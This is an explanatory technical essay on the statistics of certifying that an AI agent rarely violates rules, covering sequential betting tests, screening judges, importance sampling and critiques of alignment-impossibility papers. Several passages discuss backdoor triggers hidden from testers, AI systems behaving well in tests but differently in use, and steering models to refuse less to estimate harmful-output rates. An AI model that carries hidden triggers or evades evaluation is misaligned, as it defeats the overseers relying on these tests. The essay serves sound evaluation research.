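Wald's boundaries account for checking the results after every label, but the bound from a fixed-size test does not. An agent exactly at the target rate has a 5% chance of passing the fixed-size test. That chance rises to 7.6% if the company carries on to 47,400 labels after finding one violation. It reaches about 12% by 91,500 labels if the company recomputes the exact bound after every rollout and stops with a certificate as soon as the bound falls to 1 in 10,000.

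Each extra check gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, and the company never counts the earlier checks that went badly. If the company keeps checking for long enough, the agent is certain to pass. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note the same problem with p-values, the usual measure of how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true. Someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

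### Treating evidence as winnings

*Testing by betting* removes the need to plan the checks. A bettor starts with $1 and bets that each rollout will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were exactly ε. If the true rate is ε or higher, the game is fair or worse, so the bettor's expected wealth can't exceed $1, whatever the betting scheme and whenever the bettor quits. The bettor therefore has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, because with a better chance, the bettor could quit at $20 and come out ahead on average.

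By *Ville's inequality*, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A company that issues its certificate only when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, no matter how often it checks or why it stops.

Statisticians call the bettor's wealth an *e-process*. By the definition in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), an e-process starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time if the hypothesis is true. If V is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean rollout, the wealth after n rollouts is

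W = (1 − λ₁(V₁ − ε)) × (1 − λ₂(V₂ − ε)) × … × (1 − λₙ(Vₙ − ε)).

Each λ is the size of one bet. It must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − ε), and the bettor must choose it before seeing the label. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a product of this form to control the risk from a language model that acts only when its confidence is high enough.

A bettor who stakes everything each time loses it all at the first violation and reaches $20 after 29,956 clean rollouts, so this scheme is exactly the zero-violation test. A bettor who stakes half loses half at each violation and multiplies their wealth by about 1 + ε/2 at each clean rollout, so their wealth is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. A company that doesn't want to choose between the two schemes can give each bettor 50 cents and add up their money. The table shows when each scheme certifies the office agent.

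| Scheme | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 29,956 labels | never | never |
| Stake half | 59,900 | 73,800 | 87,600 |
| 50 cents on each | 35,300 | 87,600 | 101,500 |

Splitting the dollar costs a clean agent only 18% more labels than the zero-violation test, and the agent can still pass after a violation.

The bets can also change as labels arrive. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a language model has sampled enough answers. Its bets can depend in any way on past answers and on the scores a second model gave them, and the guarantee holds no matter how bad those scores are. A company could use a model judge's past verdicts to set its next bet. A poor judge would make the test need more labels, but it wouldn't lead the company to approve more bad agents. But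 the company must set the bet before it draws the next rollout. If it bet more on rollouts that the judge had just called harmless, violations among those might be rarer than ε even for a bad agent, and the odds would no longer be fair.

A bettor who never bets keeps $1 forever, so no agent ever passes, good or bad. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid e-process can likewise have no power if its boundary is badly chosen.

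### Upper bounds that hold at every moment

The company can also use betting to keep a running upper bound on the violation rate. It imagines one bettor for each possible rate and rules out a rate once its bettor has reached $20. The upper bound is the lowest rate ruled out so far. The successive bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which means that with 95% probability they are all correct at once, so the company may stop the test at any point.

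If every bettor stakes half, k violations in n rollouts give an upper bound of about (6.0 + 1.4k)/n. With two violations in 50,000 rollouts, the bound is 1 in 5,700. If the company had chosen 50,000 in advance, it could have used the exact fixed-size bound, which is 1 in 7,900.

As with fixed-size tests, a formula that ignores how rare violations are can require far more judgments than necessary. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers until a confidence sequence shows whether the violation probability is above or below a limit. The sequence extends Hoeffding's inequality and has a margin of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)). With a limit of 10%, about 300 answers without a violation are enough. At the office agent's target, it would need about 350 million, about 10,000 times as many as the bettor who splits the dollar.

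### Testing again after a fix

When an agent fails, the developers fix what the reviewers found, and the company tests the new version. If ten versions are exactly at the target rate and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. This is a worst case. For versions at twice the target rate, the chance of at least one pass in ten zero-violation tests is only about 2.5%. E-processes do not by themselves prevent the added risk from retesting, because each version is a new policy and its e-process starts over.

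In betting terms, dividing the 5% among the attempts means splitting $1 among them while still requiring $20 for a certificate. With ten equal shares of 10 cents, an attempt has to multiply its money 200-fold to earn a certificate. But the company doesn't need to know the number of attempts in advance, as long as the shares never add up to more than $1. It could give the first attempt half the dollar, the second a quarter, and so on, or give attempt j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), which shrinks more slowly. The table shows how many clean labels a zero-violation test then needs.

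| Attempt | Ten equal shares | Halving each time | 1/(j(j + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 36,900 | 36,900 |
| 2 | 53,000 | 43,800 | 47,900 |
| 3 | 53,000 | 50,700 | 54,800 |
| 5 | 53,000 | 64,600 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 53,000 | 99,300 | 77,000 |

Failed attempts often need far fewer labels than the one that succeeds. A version that breaks the rule once in 1,000 tasks shows its first violation after about 1,000 labels on average. Under equal shares, nine such failures followed by a test with no violations would take about 62,000 labels in total.

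The risks add up in this way even though the developers build each version in response to the last failure, provided that every attempt uses freshly drawn rollouts. If the company reuses the old tasks, the developers can fix the few that leaked and leave the rate in ordinary use almost unchanged. Winnings also cannot carry over between versions, because money won on version three is no evidence about version four.

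### Audits that go looking for weak spots

Auditors often prefer to pursue a suspicion rather than read random rollouts, and each result may then influence which case they check next and when they stop. Zhou and colleagues, who mention common advice to use 10 to 50 cases, extend betting to this kind of audit. They define a *failure mode* as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold.

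They then test two opposed hypotheses. The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m labels. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and has the answer scored. One bettor wagers on wrong answers from the start, and if that bettor reaches $20, the auditor concludes that a failure mode exists. Another bettor wagers on correct answers from label m onward, and if that bettor reaches $20, the system passes. At most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so each test can use the full 5%.

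The wait until label m is unavoidable. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can reject the auditor's null with probability above its permitted error rate, even when the auditor will find nothing. The labels before that point could equally come from an auditor who is about to find a failure mode.

One experiment simulated systems that were weak at chemistry, using 448 graduate-level science questions and a threshold of 85% correct. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 labels. Another experiment tested a real system that extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that learned from each label gradually focused on the weak categories without being told which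 ones they were.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. It means, with 95% confidence, that at least one subgroup the auditor chose from label m onward met the threshold. In the simulations, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that did have a failure mode, because they were bad at finding it. Concluding that no failure mode exists requires assuming that the auditor is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that its choices converge on a failing subgroup whenever there is one. Even then, the theorem holds only in the limit as m grows.

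The low label counts also depend on failures being common within the subgroup. An agent that leaked in 10% of tasks of every kind would have no failure mode at a threshold of 85%. If the company raised the threshold to 99.99%, the auditor would need at least 29,956 correct answers from label m onward before the agent could pass.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses confidence sequences to decide, while a test is running, where to sample and where to attempt a proof. Its tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions, following the branches in the code. A solver, which is software that checks logical formulas, then tries to prove that every input in a region gives the same result. If it succeeds, the region needs no test runs. Otherwise, DiSE can sample inputs from the region and bound the region's failure rate with a confidence sequence. The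 error in the final answer is the sampling uncertainty plus the total share of regions that DiSE has neither sampled nor proved. At each step, DiSE takes the action that is expected to reduce this error most relative to the computation it requires.

DiSE chooses each step based on earlier results, so fixed-size intervals would lose their guarantee. It instead uses confidence sequences and divides δ equally among the largest number of regions it may create. In one example, a simple safety monitor receives an input of 50 or more only 0.57% of the time. One call to the solver proves the monitor safe for all smaller inputs, which makes a draw from the remaining region 176 times as informative as a draw from ordinary use.

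Certifying a target of one failure in a billion runs takes three billion clean runs. A proof that covers all but a thousandth of use cuts that to three million, and one that covers all but a millionth cuts it to 3,000. The gain depends heavily on the program. On 126 benchmark programs, DiSE found the exact rate for 59, compared with 51 for proof alone. Sampling alone found no exact rates, but it gave a narrower interval than DiSE on 62 programs, and DiSE did better on the other 64.

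DiSE works on deterministic programs that do simple arithmetic on whole numbers, with a known distribution of inputs. It can't analyze the language model inside the office agent, but engineers might be able to prove something about the permission code around the model, which would reduce the number of tasks reviewers have to check, as access logs can. If the company draws rollouts only from the unproved tasks, it also has to measure accurately what share of ordinary use those tasks make up. With 2,995 clean labels, it can certify the agent at 1 in 10,000 if that share is 10%, but only at 1 in 5,000 if it is 20%. Measuring the share takes no human labels, because a program can count how many ordinary tasks the proof covers.

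## Choosing which rollouts people judge: what can be proved

A company can leave a rollout unread if access logs or a proof show that it can't be a violation. Usually the company has something weaker, such as a hunch about where the agent goes wrong or a program that ranks rollouts by how suspicious they look. Since rollouts are easy to generate, it could produce a million and ask people to judge only the few hundred most suspicious. Whether this reduces the number of labels needed for a certificate depends on what the company knows about where violations occur and how it learned this.

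### When violations could be anywhere

Suppose the company has a pool of a million rollouts and no idea which might be violations. It can use all the earlier verdicts to choose which rollout reviewers read next. The pool may contain no violations, or it may contain 100 scattered at random, which is exactly the target rate of 1 in 10,000.

Until reviewers find a violation, every verdict is "no violation", whichever agent is being tested. Up to that point, a strategy that chooses rollouts based on earlier verdicts therefore selects the same ones the company could have listed beforehand. A list of m rollouts misses every scattered violation with probability about (1 − ε)^m, the same as for a random sample, so the company still needs about ln(1/δ)/ε labels, or roughly 30,000.

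Adding randomness to the strategy doesn't help, because a randomised strategy only picks a fixed list at random. Letting the test fail a few spotless agents doesn't help much either. A test that fails 5% of them still needs 29,443 labels.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a version of this limit in which the tester may invent situations as well as draw them from a pool. The proof hides the violations with a randomly chosen hash function, which assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1. An input is a violation if its number is below ε. Whatever the tester has seen so far, the next new input is a violation with probability exactly ε.

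Srivastava adds these chances together and concludes that m queries find a violation with probability at most mε. That bound alone would allow a test with only 9,500 labels. But multiplying the chances of a miss gives (1 − ε)^m, which brings the requirement back to 29,956 labels.

Inventing situations doesn't help against a planted trigger either. In another of Srivastava's constructions, each input has two parts, and the agent misbehaves only if a secret one-way function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the key can produce such inputs, so every input in deployment could cause a violation, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing one. The result depends on the tester being unable to run the function forwards, because a tester who could do so would be able to pick any second part, compute the matching first part, and trigger the behaviour.

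These limits apply only to certifying an agent. With a good guess about which rollouts to judge, people can still identify a bad agent from a few labels, as in the audits by Zhou and colleagues.

### Structure that saves labels

Real violations have some structure, unlike violations scattered by a hash function. Suppose the company knows that its agent leaks whenever an e-mail thread is longer than some unknown length, and never when it is shorter. It can sort the pool by thread length and have a reviewer judge the rollout in the middle. If that rollout is clean, the threshold is higher, and if it is a violation, the threshold is lower. Each label halves the remaining range, so 14 labels locate the threshold to within 1/10,000 of the pool. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses this as the standard example of an exponential saving. Locating a threshold to within a fraction ε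 of the pool takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random examples and log(1/ε) with binary search.

A certificate takes even fewer labels, just one, because the company only needs to know that the threshold is high enough, not exactly where it is. The reviewer reads the rollout with the 100th-longest thread out of the million. If it is clean, every rollout with a shorter thread is clean too, so the pool contains at most 99 violations. To cover future tasks as well, the company could have the reviewer read the 80th-longest instead, which leaves a margin for chance differences between the pool and future tasks.

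Most of this saving disappears if the pattern is slightly looser. Suppose the agent leaks when the thread's length is between two unknown values. A clean verdict at one length is then little evidence about threads that are somewhat longer or shorter. If at least 100 of the million rollouts fall in that range, the company can read every 100th rollout in order of length and be certain of reading one that leaks. That takes 10,000 labels, a third of the usual number, but a target ten times stricter would still take ten times as many.

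Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difference with the *star number*. The star number is the size of the largest set of rollouts where, for some pattern of verdicts the company considers possible, flipping the verdict on any one rollout and leaving the others in the set alone gives another possible pattern. For thresholds it is 2, because only the nearest rollout on each side of the threshold can flip alone. For bands it is infinite, because if every rollout is clean, a narrow enough band can turn any single one into a violation.

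Hanneke and Yang prove that when labels contain no errors, learning which items are positive takes at least on the order of the star number or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller. The star number is also infinite for a straight-line boundary in two or more measurements. So knowing that leaks depend on a weighted sum of thread length and number of attachments may not be enough to bring the number of labels below the order of 1/ε if the weights are unknown. These results are for the worst-case distribution of situations, and Hanneke and Yang point out that some distributions allow large savings.

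The company also has to know that the pattern holds, not just find it plausible. An agent that leaks on very long threads might also leak in 1 of every 5,000 short ones, and a single label near the top of the list would almost certainly miss this. Testing the pattern to within 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels, because the test has to distinguish an agent with scattered violations from a spotless one. The spotless agent fits the pattern, with the threshold above the longest thread, while the other agent does not.

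### What a screening score can save

A company is more likely to have a score than a neat pattern. Suppose a model judge flags 1% of all rollouts, and the company knows that these include at least 90% of the agent's violations. If the agent's violation rate is at least 1 in 10,000, flagged violations make up at least 0.9 in 10,000 of all rollouts. Since only 1 in 100 rollouts is flagged, at least 0.9% of the flagged rollouts are violations.

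The company therefore only has to show that the rate among flagged rollouts is below 0.9%. That takes about ln 20/0.009, or 333, clean labels drawn at random from the flagged rollouts. It has to generate some 33,000 rollouts to obtain them, but people read only the 333, in about 28 hours and at a cost of roughly $1,400. In general, if the judge flags a share f of rollouts and its *sensitivity*, the share of violations it catches, is at least s, the number of labels is

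n ≈ f × ln(1/δ) ÷ (s × ε).

The company can measure f by counting, without human labels, but it also has to know s. When f is 1%, the number of labels depends on s as follows.

| Share of violations known to be flagged | Labels for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300 |
| 90% | 333 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 10% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 |

The judge in the bottom row does no better than picking rollouts at random, since it flags 1% of all rollouts and catches 1% of violations. In the other rows, even a mediocre judge would save most of the work. The company would need just 600 labels even if it could only be sure that the judge catches half the violations.

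If the judge catches exactly 90% of violations, an agent whose violation rate is a tenth of the target passes the 333-label test about 74% of the time, the same as with the plain test, so the 333-label test doesn't save labels by failing good agents more often.

### The cost of knowing that the score works

To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 90% of violations, the company needs at least 29 representative violations, and the judge must flag all of them. A judge that catches exactly 90% would flag 28 out of 28 slightly more than 5% of the time, and 29 out of 29 slightly less than 5% of the time. If the judge misses one, the company needs 46 violations in total.

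If 1 in 10,000 rollouts contains a violation, finding 29 violations by random labelling takes about 290,000 labels on average. That is 13 reviewer-years and $1.2 million, nearly ten times the cost of the test that the judge was supposed to replace. An agent good enough to certify would have even rarer violations, and at 1 in 100,000, finding 29 takes about 2.9 million labels.

If people read only the rollouts the judge flagged, they would find violations much faster, but the judge would have flagged every violation they found. Its sensitivity would therefore appear to be 100%, however many violations it missed.

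The company could instead collect violations from older versions of the agent, from weaker models, or from staged cases, but it would then have to assume that the judge catches the new agent's violations as reliably as it catches these. Development can make this assumption false. Suppose an early version breaks the rule once in 1,000 tasks, and the judge catches 90% of its violations. The developers use the judge to find failures and remove every kind it flags. The remaining violations occur once in 10,000 tasks, and the judge catches none of them. The finished agent is exactly at the target rate, so it should pass the 333-label test at most 5% of the time, but it would pass every time.

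Bounding violations among the unflagged rollouts directly, without using sensitivity, saves the company no labels. In the worst case, all the violations are unflagged, so the company needs about 29,656 clean labels on unflagged rollouts, 99% of the original number. It needs another 300 on flagged rollouts, in case all the violations are there. The total is 29,956, split in the same proportions as in a plain random sample.

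The score might instead come from a *probe*, a program that reads a model's internal state to detect when it has entered an unsafe mode. Srivastava proves how many samples are enough to estimate the risk in deployment using a probe. For an estimate within 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the formula gives nearly ten billion samples, even with a perfect probe. Most of these samples are unnecessary, because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rare events. The more important limitation is that the method assumes the probe's error rates are known. For a rare unsafe mode, measuring them raises the same problem as measuring the judge's sensitivity.

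A judge of unknown sensitivity is still useful for rejecting agents. If it catches 90% of violations, reviewers who read flagged rollouts will find their first violation after about 111 labels on average, instead of 10,000, in an agent that violates rules at the target rate. The company could run this check before each full test and send back the agents that fail. Reviewers can also use a score without trusting it completely, by reading some unflagged rollouts chosen with known probability and weighting them accordingly, as in importance sampling.

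### Testing a class of functions

Some theorems in *property testing* appear to reduce the number of labels much further, because the number needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the function being tested. A property tester decides whether an unknown function belongs to some class or is far from every function in it. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ.

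*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) adapts property testing to settings where unlabelled examples are easy to get and labels are hard to get. Earlier work mostly let the tester request a label for any input, but some inputs can't be labelled. For example, researchers can run a costly medical test on any patient in their database, but they can't find out whether the same patient would still be ill at a different height and age. In *active testing*, the tester draws a pool of examples and can request labels only for examples in that pool. With probability at least 2/3, it must accept a function that belongs to the class and reject one that is at a distance of ε or more from the class.

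One of their examples is a function that equals 1 on at most d intervals of a line and 0 elsewhere. Learning such a function takes a number of labels proportional to d, while the number needed to test whether a function has this form doesn't depend on d. For linear separators in n dimensions, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution, learning takes on the order of n labels and testing takes on the order of √n.

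Blum and Hu (2017), in *Active Tolerant Testing*, consider functions that are close to a union of d intervals but not exactly one. A function might need 10,000 intervals for an exact description but be very close to one with 100, and a useful test should accept it. Their method estimates a function's distance to the nearest union of d intervals to within ±ε, again with a number of labels that doesn't depend on d.

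Certifying a system is a simple case of this framework. Let the function be 1 on violations and 0 on clean rollouts, and let the class contain only the function that is 0 everywhere. The distance to the class is then the violation rate, and the zero-violation test is a property tester. It needs 10,986 labels at the lower confidence of 2/3.

The theorems about intervals don't reduce this number. The number of labels they require doesn't depend on d, but it grows as 1/ε⁴ for Balcan and colleagues and as (1/ε⁶) log(1/ε) for Blum and Hu. At ε = 1 in 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10^16 and 10^25 labels. These are upper bounds for methods meant for a large d and a coarse tolerance, and better methods may exist. But every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, because the all-clean function is a union of intervals, and a tester must distinguish it from a function with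 scattered violations.

Passing such a test would not make an agent safe either, because the class describes the shape of the violations and not their total share, which is what a certificate limits. For example, if an agent leaks on every thread between 200 and 2,000 words, its violations form a single interval, but those threads may be half of all its work.

Blum and Hu also show how to predict, before paying for a large labelled data set, how accurate a classifier trained on it would be. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example, the tester draws a random case, finds its nearest neighbour in the pool, and gets labels for just those two to see whether they agree. A company could use this to decide whether a certain kind of screening model is worth training. It would need to consider more than accuracy, though, because if one rollout in 10,000 contains a violation, a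 model that calls every rollout clean is 99.99% accurate.

### A lower bound on learning

Another well-known limit applies to training a classifier from imperfect labels. Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that if the best classifier in a family has error rate η, finding one with error rate at most η + τ can take η²/τ² labels, even if the learner chooses which examples to label. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised this bound to the order of dη²/τ², where d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its classifiers can fit.

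The proof puts most of the probability on one example with an obvious label and spreads the rest over d − 1 examples whose labels are nearly random. An active learner can ignore the obvious example, but it has to request labels for each of the others many times to find out which label is more likely. Learning from random examples takes even more labels, on the order of dη/τ².

The bound would matter to a company that wanted to train its own model judge. If the best judge in the family disagrees with reviewers 5% of the time, coming within one percentage point of that rate can take on the order of 25d labels, and coming within 0.01 percentage points can take on the order of 250,000d. Choosing examples well still saves some labels in practice. In experiments on five standard data sets, Beygelzimer and colleagues' method requested between 40% and 82% of the labels and reached error rates similar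 to or better than those of ordinary learning.

None of this limits a certificate for one fixed policy. The company only has to show that violations are rare, not learn which rollouts they are, and a random sample can show this however complicated their pattern is. If some classifier in the family made no errors, η would be zero and the bound would disappear, but the company would still need its 29,956 labels.

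### "Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment"

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that training on human feedback leaves a gap between what a system learns and what people want. The system learns a policy from people's preferences between pairs of actions. The feedback has a bias of size b in a small share α of contexts and, in the formal model, is a coin toss everywhere else. The system has to work out which of two possible worlds it is in, where the worlds differ only in which actions are better in the rare contexts.

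The main theorem gives a minimum for the learner's expected loss, in the worse of the two worlds, after n contexts:

loss ≥ (γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4b × atanh(2b), or about 8b² for a small bias.

Here γ measures how much is at stake in the rare contexts. The minimum shrinks exponentially as n grows, although the paper calls the result a finite-sample impossibility. If the rare contexts are 1% of the total and people favour one action by 60 to 40, the minimum falls to a hundredth of γ after about 4,000 contexts. The theorem shows that rare contexts with weak feedback take a lot of data, in proportion to 1/(αb²), but not that the gap persists however much data is collected.

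Gaikwad then adds an oracle that identifies the rare contexts. The learner requests feedback only in those contexts and follows the majority. With the same numbers, 230 labels are enough to reduce the expected loss to a hundredth of γ. Finding the contexts to label takes about 23,000 draws. Gaikwad counts all of these as queries, but people need to judge only 230. The oracle is a screening score with perfect sensitivity and no false alarms, and it saves labels for the same reason other screening scores do.

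The paper's formula for an imperfect oracle understates the number of labels needed, because it accounts for missed contexts but not false alarms. If the oracle catches 90% of the rare contexts and also flags 1% of the others, about half of the labels are coin tosses. The majority vote then needs about 1,000 labels to be as reliable as before.

Taken literally, the paper's two-action example also implies that no amount of feedback could separate the two worlds, with or without the oracle. The better action and the direction of the bias both differ between the worlds, so people prefer the same action in each, once because it is better and once because they are misled. The proofs avoid this by assuming that the recorded preferences do differ between the worlds, so the feedback in the theorems is weak but still informative.

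The literal version is more worrying for a certificate. If reviewers consistently mistake a certain kind of violation for acceptable behaviour, more labels from the same reviewers will not reveal it. The theorems are about learning a policy, and they don't change the number of labels needed to check a fixed policy when the verdicts are correct.

### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025) claims more broadly in *The Alignment Trap* that checking the safety of a capable AI system is computationally intractable. The central theorem is that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In problems of this kind, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but every known method that can always establish a yes takes exponentially long in the worst cases.

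The proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. It builds a policy whose inputs are the 2^m possible settings of those variables, and which behaves safely on a setting exactly when that setting makes the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every setting, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem. If the formula is not always true, the policy is unsafe on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so the theorem also covers tests that tolerate a rate of unsafe behaviour below 1/2^m.

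That condition excludes nearly every case in which someone would want a statistical certificate. For a target of 1 in 10,000, it holds only when m is 13 or less. The policy then has at most 8,192 possible inputs, which reviewers could read in about 700 hours. Because 1/2^m gets smaller as m grows, greater complexity moves a fixed tolerance out of the intractable region. Yao argues that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within that region for any sufficiently complex system, but it does so only up to m = 29.

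A random test avoids the difficulty because it accepts a 5% chance of passing a bad policy and is not designed to find a single failing input among 2^100. It requires 29,956 labels regardless of how many possible inputs the policy has.

Another of Yao's theorems does apply to certificates. It shows that learning to avoid a disaster that occurs with probability p takes a number of real-world samples that grows as 1/p, as in the rule of three. Yao is right that people could never judge enough rollouts for a target of one in a billion, but the obstacle is the amount of reading, not computational complexity.

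Yao also defends the focus on worst cases, arguing that a capable system may search for situations where its safeguards fail, that it may behave well in tests and differently in use, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. These are serious reasons to doubt that a low violation rate under a tested distribution is enough. They may call for a stricter target, a different distribution, or another kind of guarantee, but they don't make the rate harder to bound.

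In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) is sympathetic to Yao's conclusion but more careful about the theorem. Großmann cites the theorem alongside Agarwal's 2026 proof that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. A certificate for one policy and one distribution of use covers such a restricted case.

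## Experiments that make rare failures frequent enough to measure

A screening score picks suspicious rollouts from those the agent has already produced. A tester can also change how the rollouts are produced so that violations occur much more often, then correct the measured rate for the change. Researchers have used this method to estimate the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. They could check their estimates because they chose events whose true rates they could find by other means. A company testing a new agent usually can't check its estimate this way, which limits how far the method can replace a random test.

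### How importance sampling corrects the rate

The standard correction is *importance sampling*. Suppose the company builds an altered version of the office agent that leaks more readily. Statisticians call the altered version the *proposal*. Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces rollout y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Reviewers judge n rollouts from the proposal, and the company estimates the violation rate as

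p̂ = (1/n) × Σ V(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

where V is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean rollout. The ratio P/Q is the rollout's *weight*. If the proposal produces a particular leak a thousand times as often as the original agent does, that leak counts as a thousandth of a violation.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. The proposal produces each violation y with probability Q(y), so y contributes Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = P(y) to the expected value of the estimate. These contributions add up to the total probability of violations under the original agent. This holds for any proposal that gives every possible violation some chance of appearing.

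Sampling from the proposal can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the office agent's violation rate is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal makes every kind of leak exactly a thousand times more frequent, so that one task in ten contains a leak. In 1,000 labels, reviewers find about 100 leaks, and the standard error of the estimate is 9.5% of the true rate. Rollouts from the original agent would need about 1.1 million labels to reach the same precision.

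Real proposals amplify some violations more than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the proposal's violation rate, and D is the squared relative spread of the weights among the proposal's violations. The first part shrinks as violations become more common. The second is zero if the proposal amplifies every violation by the same factor, and can be very large otherwise.

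For example, suppose half of the office agent's leaks happen in e-mails and half in calendar invitations. The proposal leaks by e-mail in one task in ten, but by calendar only once in a million tasks, which is less often than the original agent. A sample of 1,000 rollouts has a 99.9% chance of containing no calendar leak. The estimate is then about half the true rate, but its apparent standard error is only about 10%, because all the e-mail leaks have the same small weight. About once in 1,000 repetitions, a calendar leak appears, and its weight of 50 raises the estimate to 1 in 20, about 500 times the true rate. These rare overestimates bring the average over all repetitions up to the true rate, although nearly every single estimate is too low.

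With language models, the company can compute the weights exactly if it has access to the model's probabilities. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of a rollout is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. The probabilities of e-mails, files and other inputs cancel out, provided the environment responds to the same action in the same way. But small differences multiply, so if the probabilities under the two versions of the agent differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from one by a factor of about 21,000.

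### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. They left the agents unchanged and altered the mix of situations, such as the shape of the track or the body's starting pose. A neural network predicts the probability f(x) that the agent will fail in situation x. The tester draws situations from the ordinary distribution, keeps each one with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on those kept. Each failure then counts in proportion to 1/√f(x).

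When chance also affects the outcome of a run, sampling situations by the square root of their failure probability gives the smallest variance. A situation that is 100 times as likely to end in failure should be run 10 times as often. Running it 100 times as often would make the safer situations so rare in the sample that an occasional failure in one would have a very large weight.

Learning f is the hard part. The humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 runs, so 300,000 runs, about as many as its training took, would have produced only about three falls to learn from. Uesato and colleagues instead learned f from the training record, which included earlier versions of the agent that fell much more often. This works if weak and strong versions fail in similar situations. If they don't, the estimate is still unbiased as long as f is never zero, but it is less precise.

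The guided test needed 750 runs in driving to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random sampling. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. Finding a failure took far fewer runs than measuring the rate. For the median humanoid agent, testing with the predictor found the first fall after 33 runs on average, while random testing took 110,000.

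The simulator supplied all the labels by checking whether the car had hit a wall or the humanoid's head had dropped below a set height. At five minutes per run, people could judge 750 runs in about 63 hours and 15,000 in 1,250 hours. They could not also label the hundreds of thousands of runs used to train the predictor. A model judge could label those, because its mistakes would make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

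Uesato and colleagues knew that the guided estimates were accurate because they had also run the agents at random, 5 million times in driving and 20 million times for the humanoid. For other settings, they suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and trusting the random test if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs. If the random test finds nothing, the tester still has to rely on the predictor.

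### Steering a language model toward harmful answers

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and some of the answers may be harmful even if most are refusals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

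Their proposal model is the original model with a vector added to its internal activations to make it refuse less often. Two adjustments keep the importance weights moderate. The proposal model mixes in some of the original model's probabilities at each token, and after a set number of tokens, it hands over to the original model, so later tokens have a ratio of one. They use a pilot sample on a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the vector, the proportion of the mix and the number of tokens before the handover.

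With this method, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method generally matched the estimates from random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison is weak at these low rates, because the reference for each request was a count of harmful answers among 10,000 random ones. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that count would average one, and a count of exactly one gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with a reference count of zero, which would occur 37% of the time at that rate.

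A fine-tuned model, the StrongREJECT judge, decided which answers were harmful. In a second experiment, on flattery and made-up facts, GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers. Even rare errors by the judge matter here. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, 63% of perfectly safe requests would show at least one "harmful" answer in 10,000 attempts.

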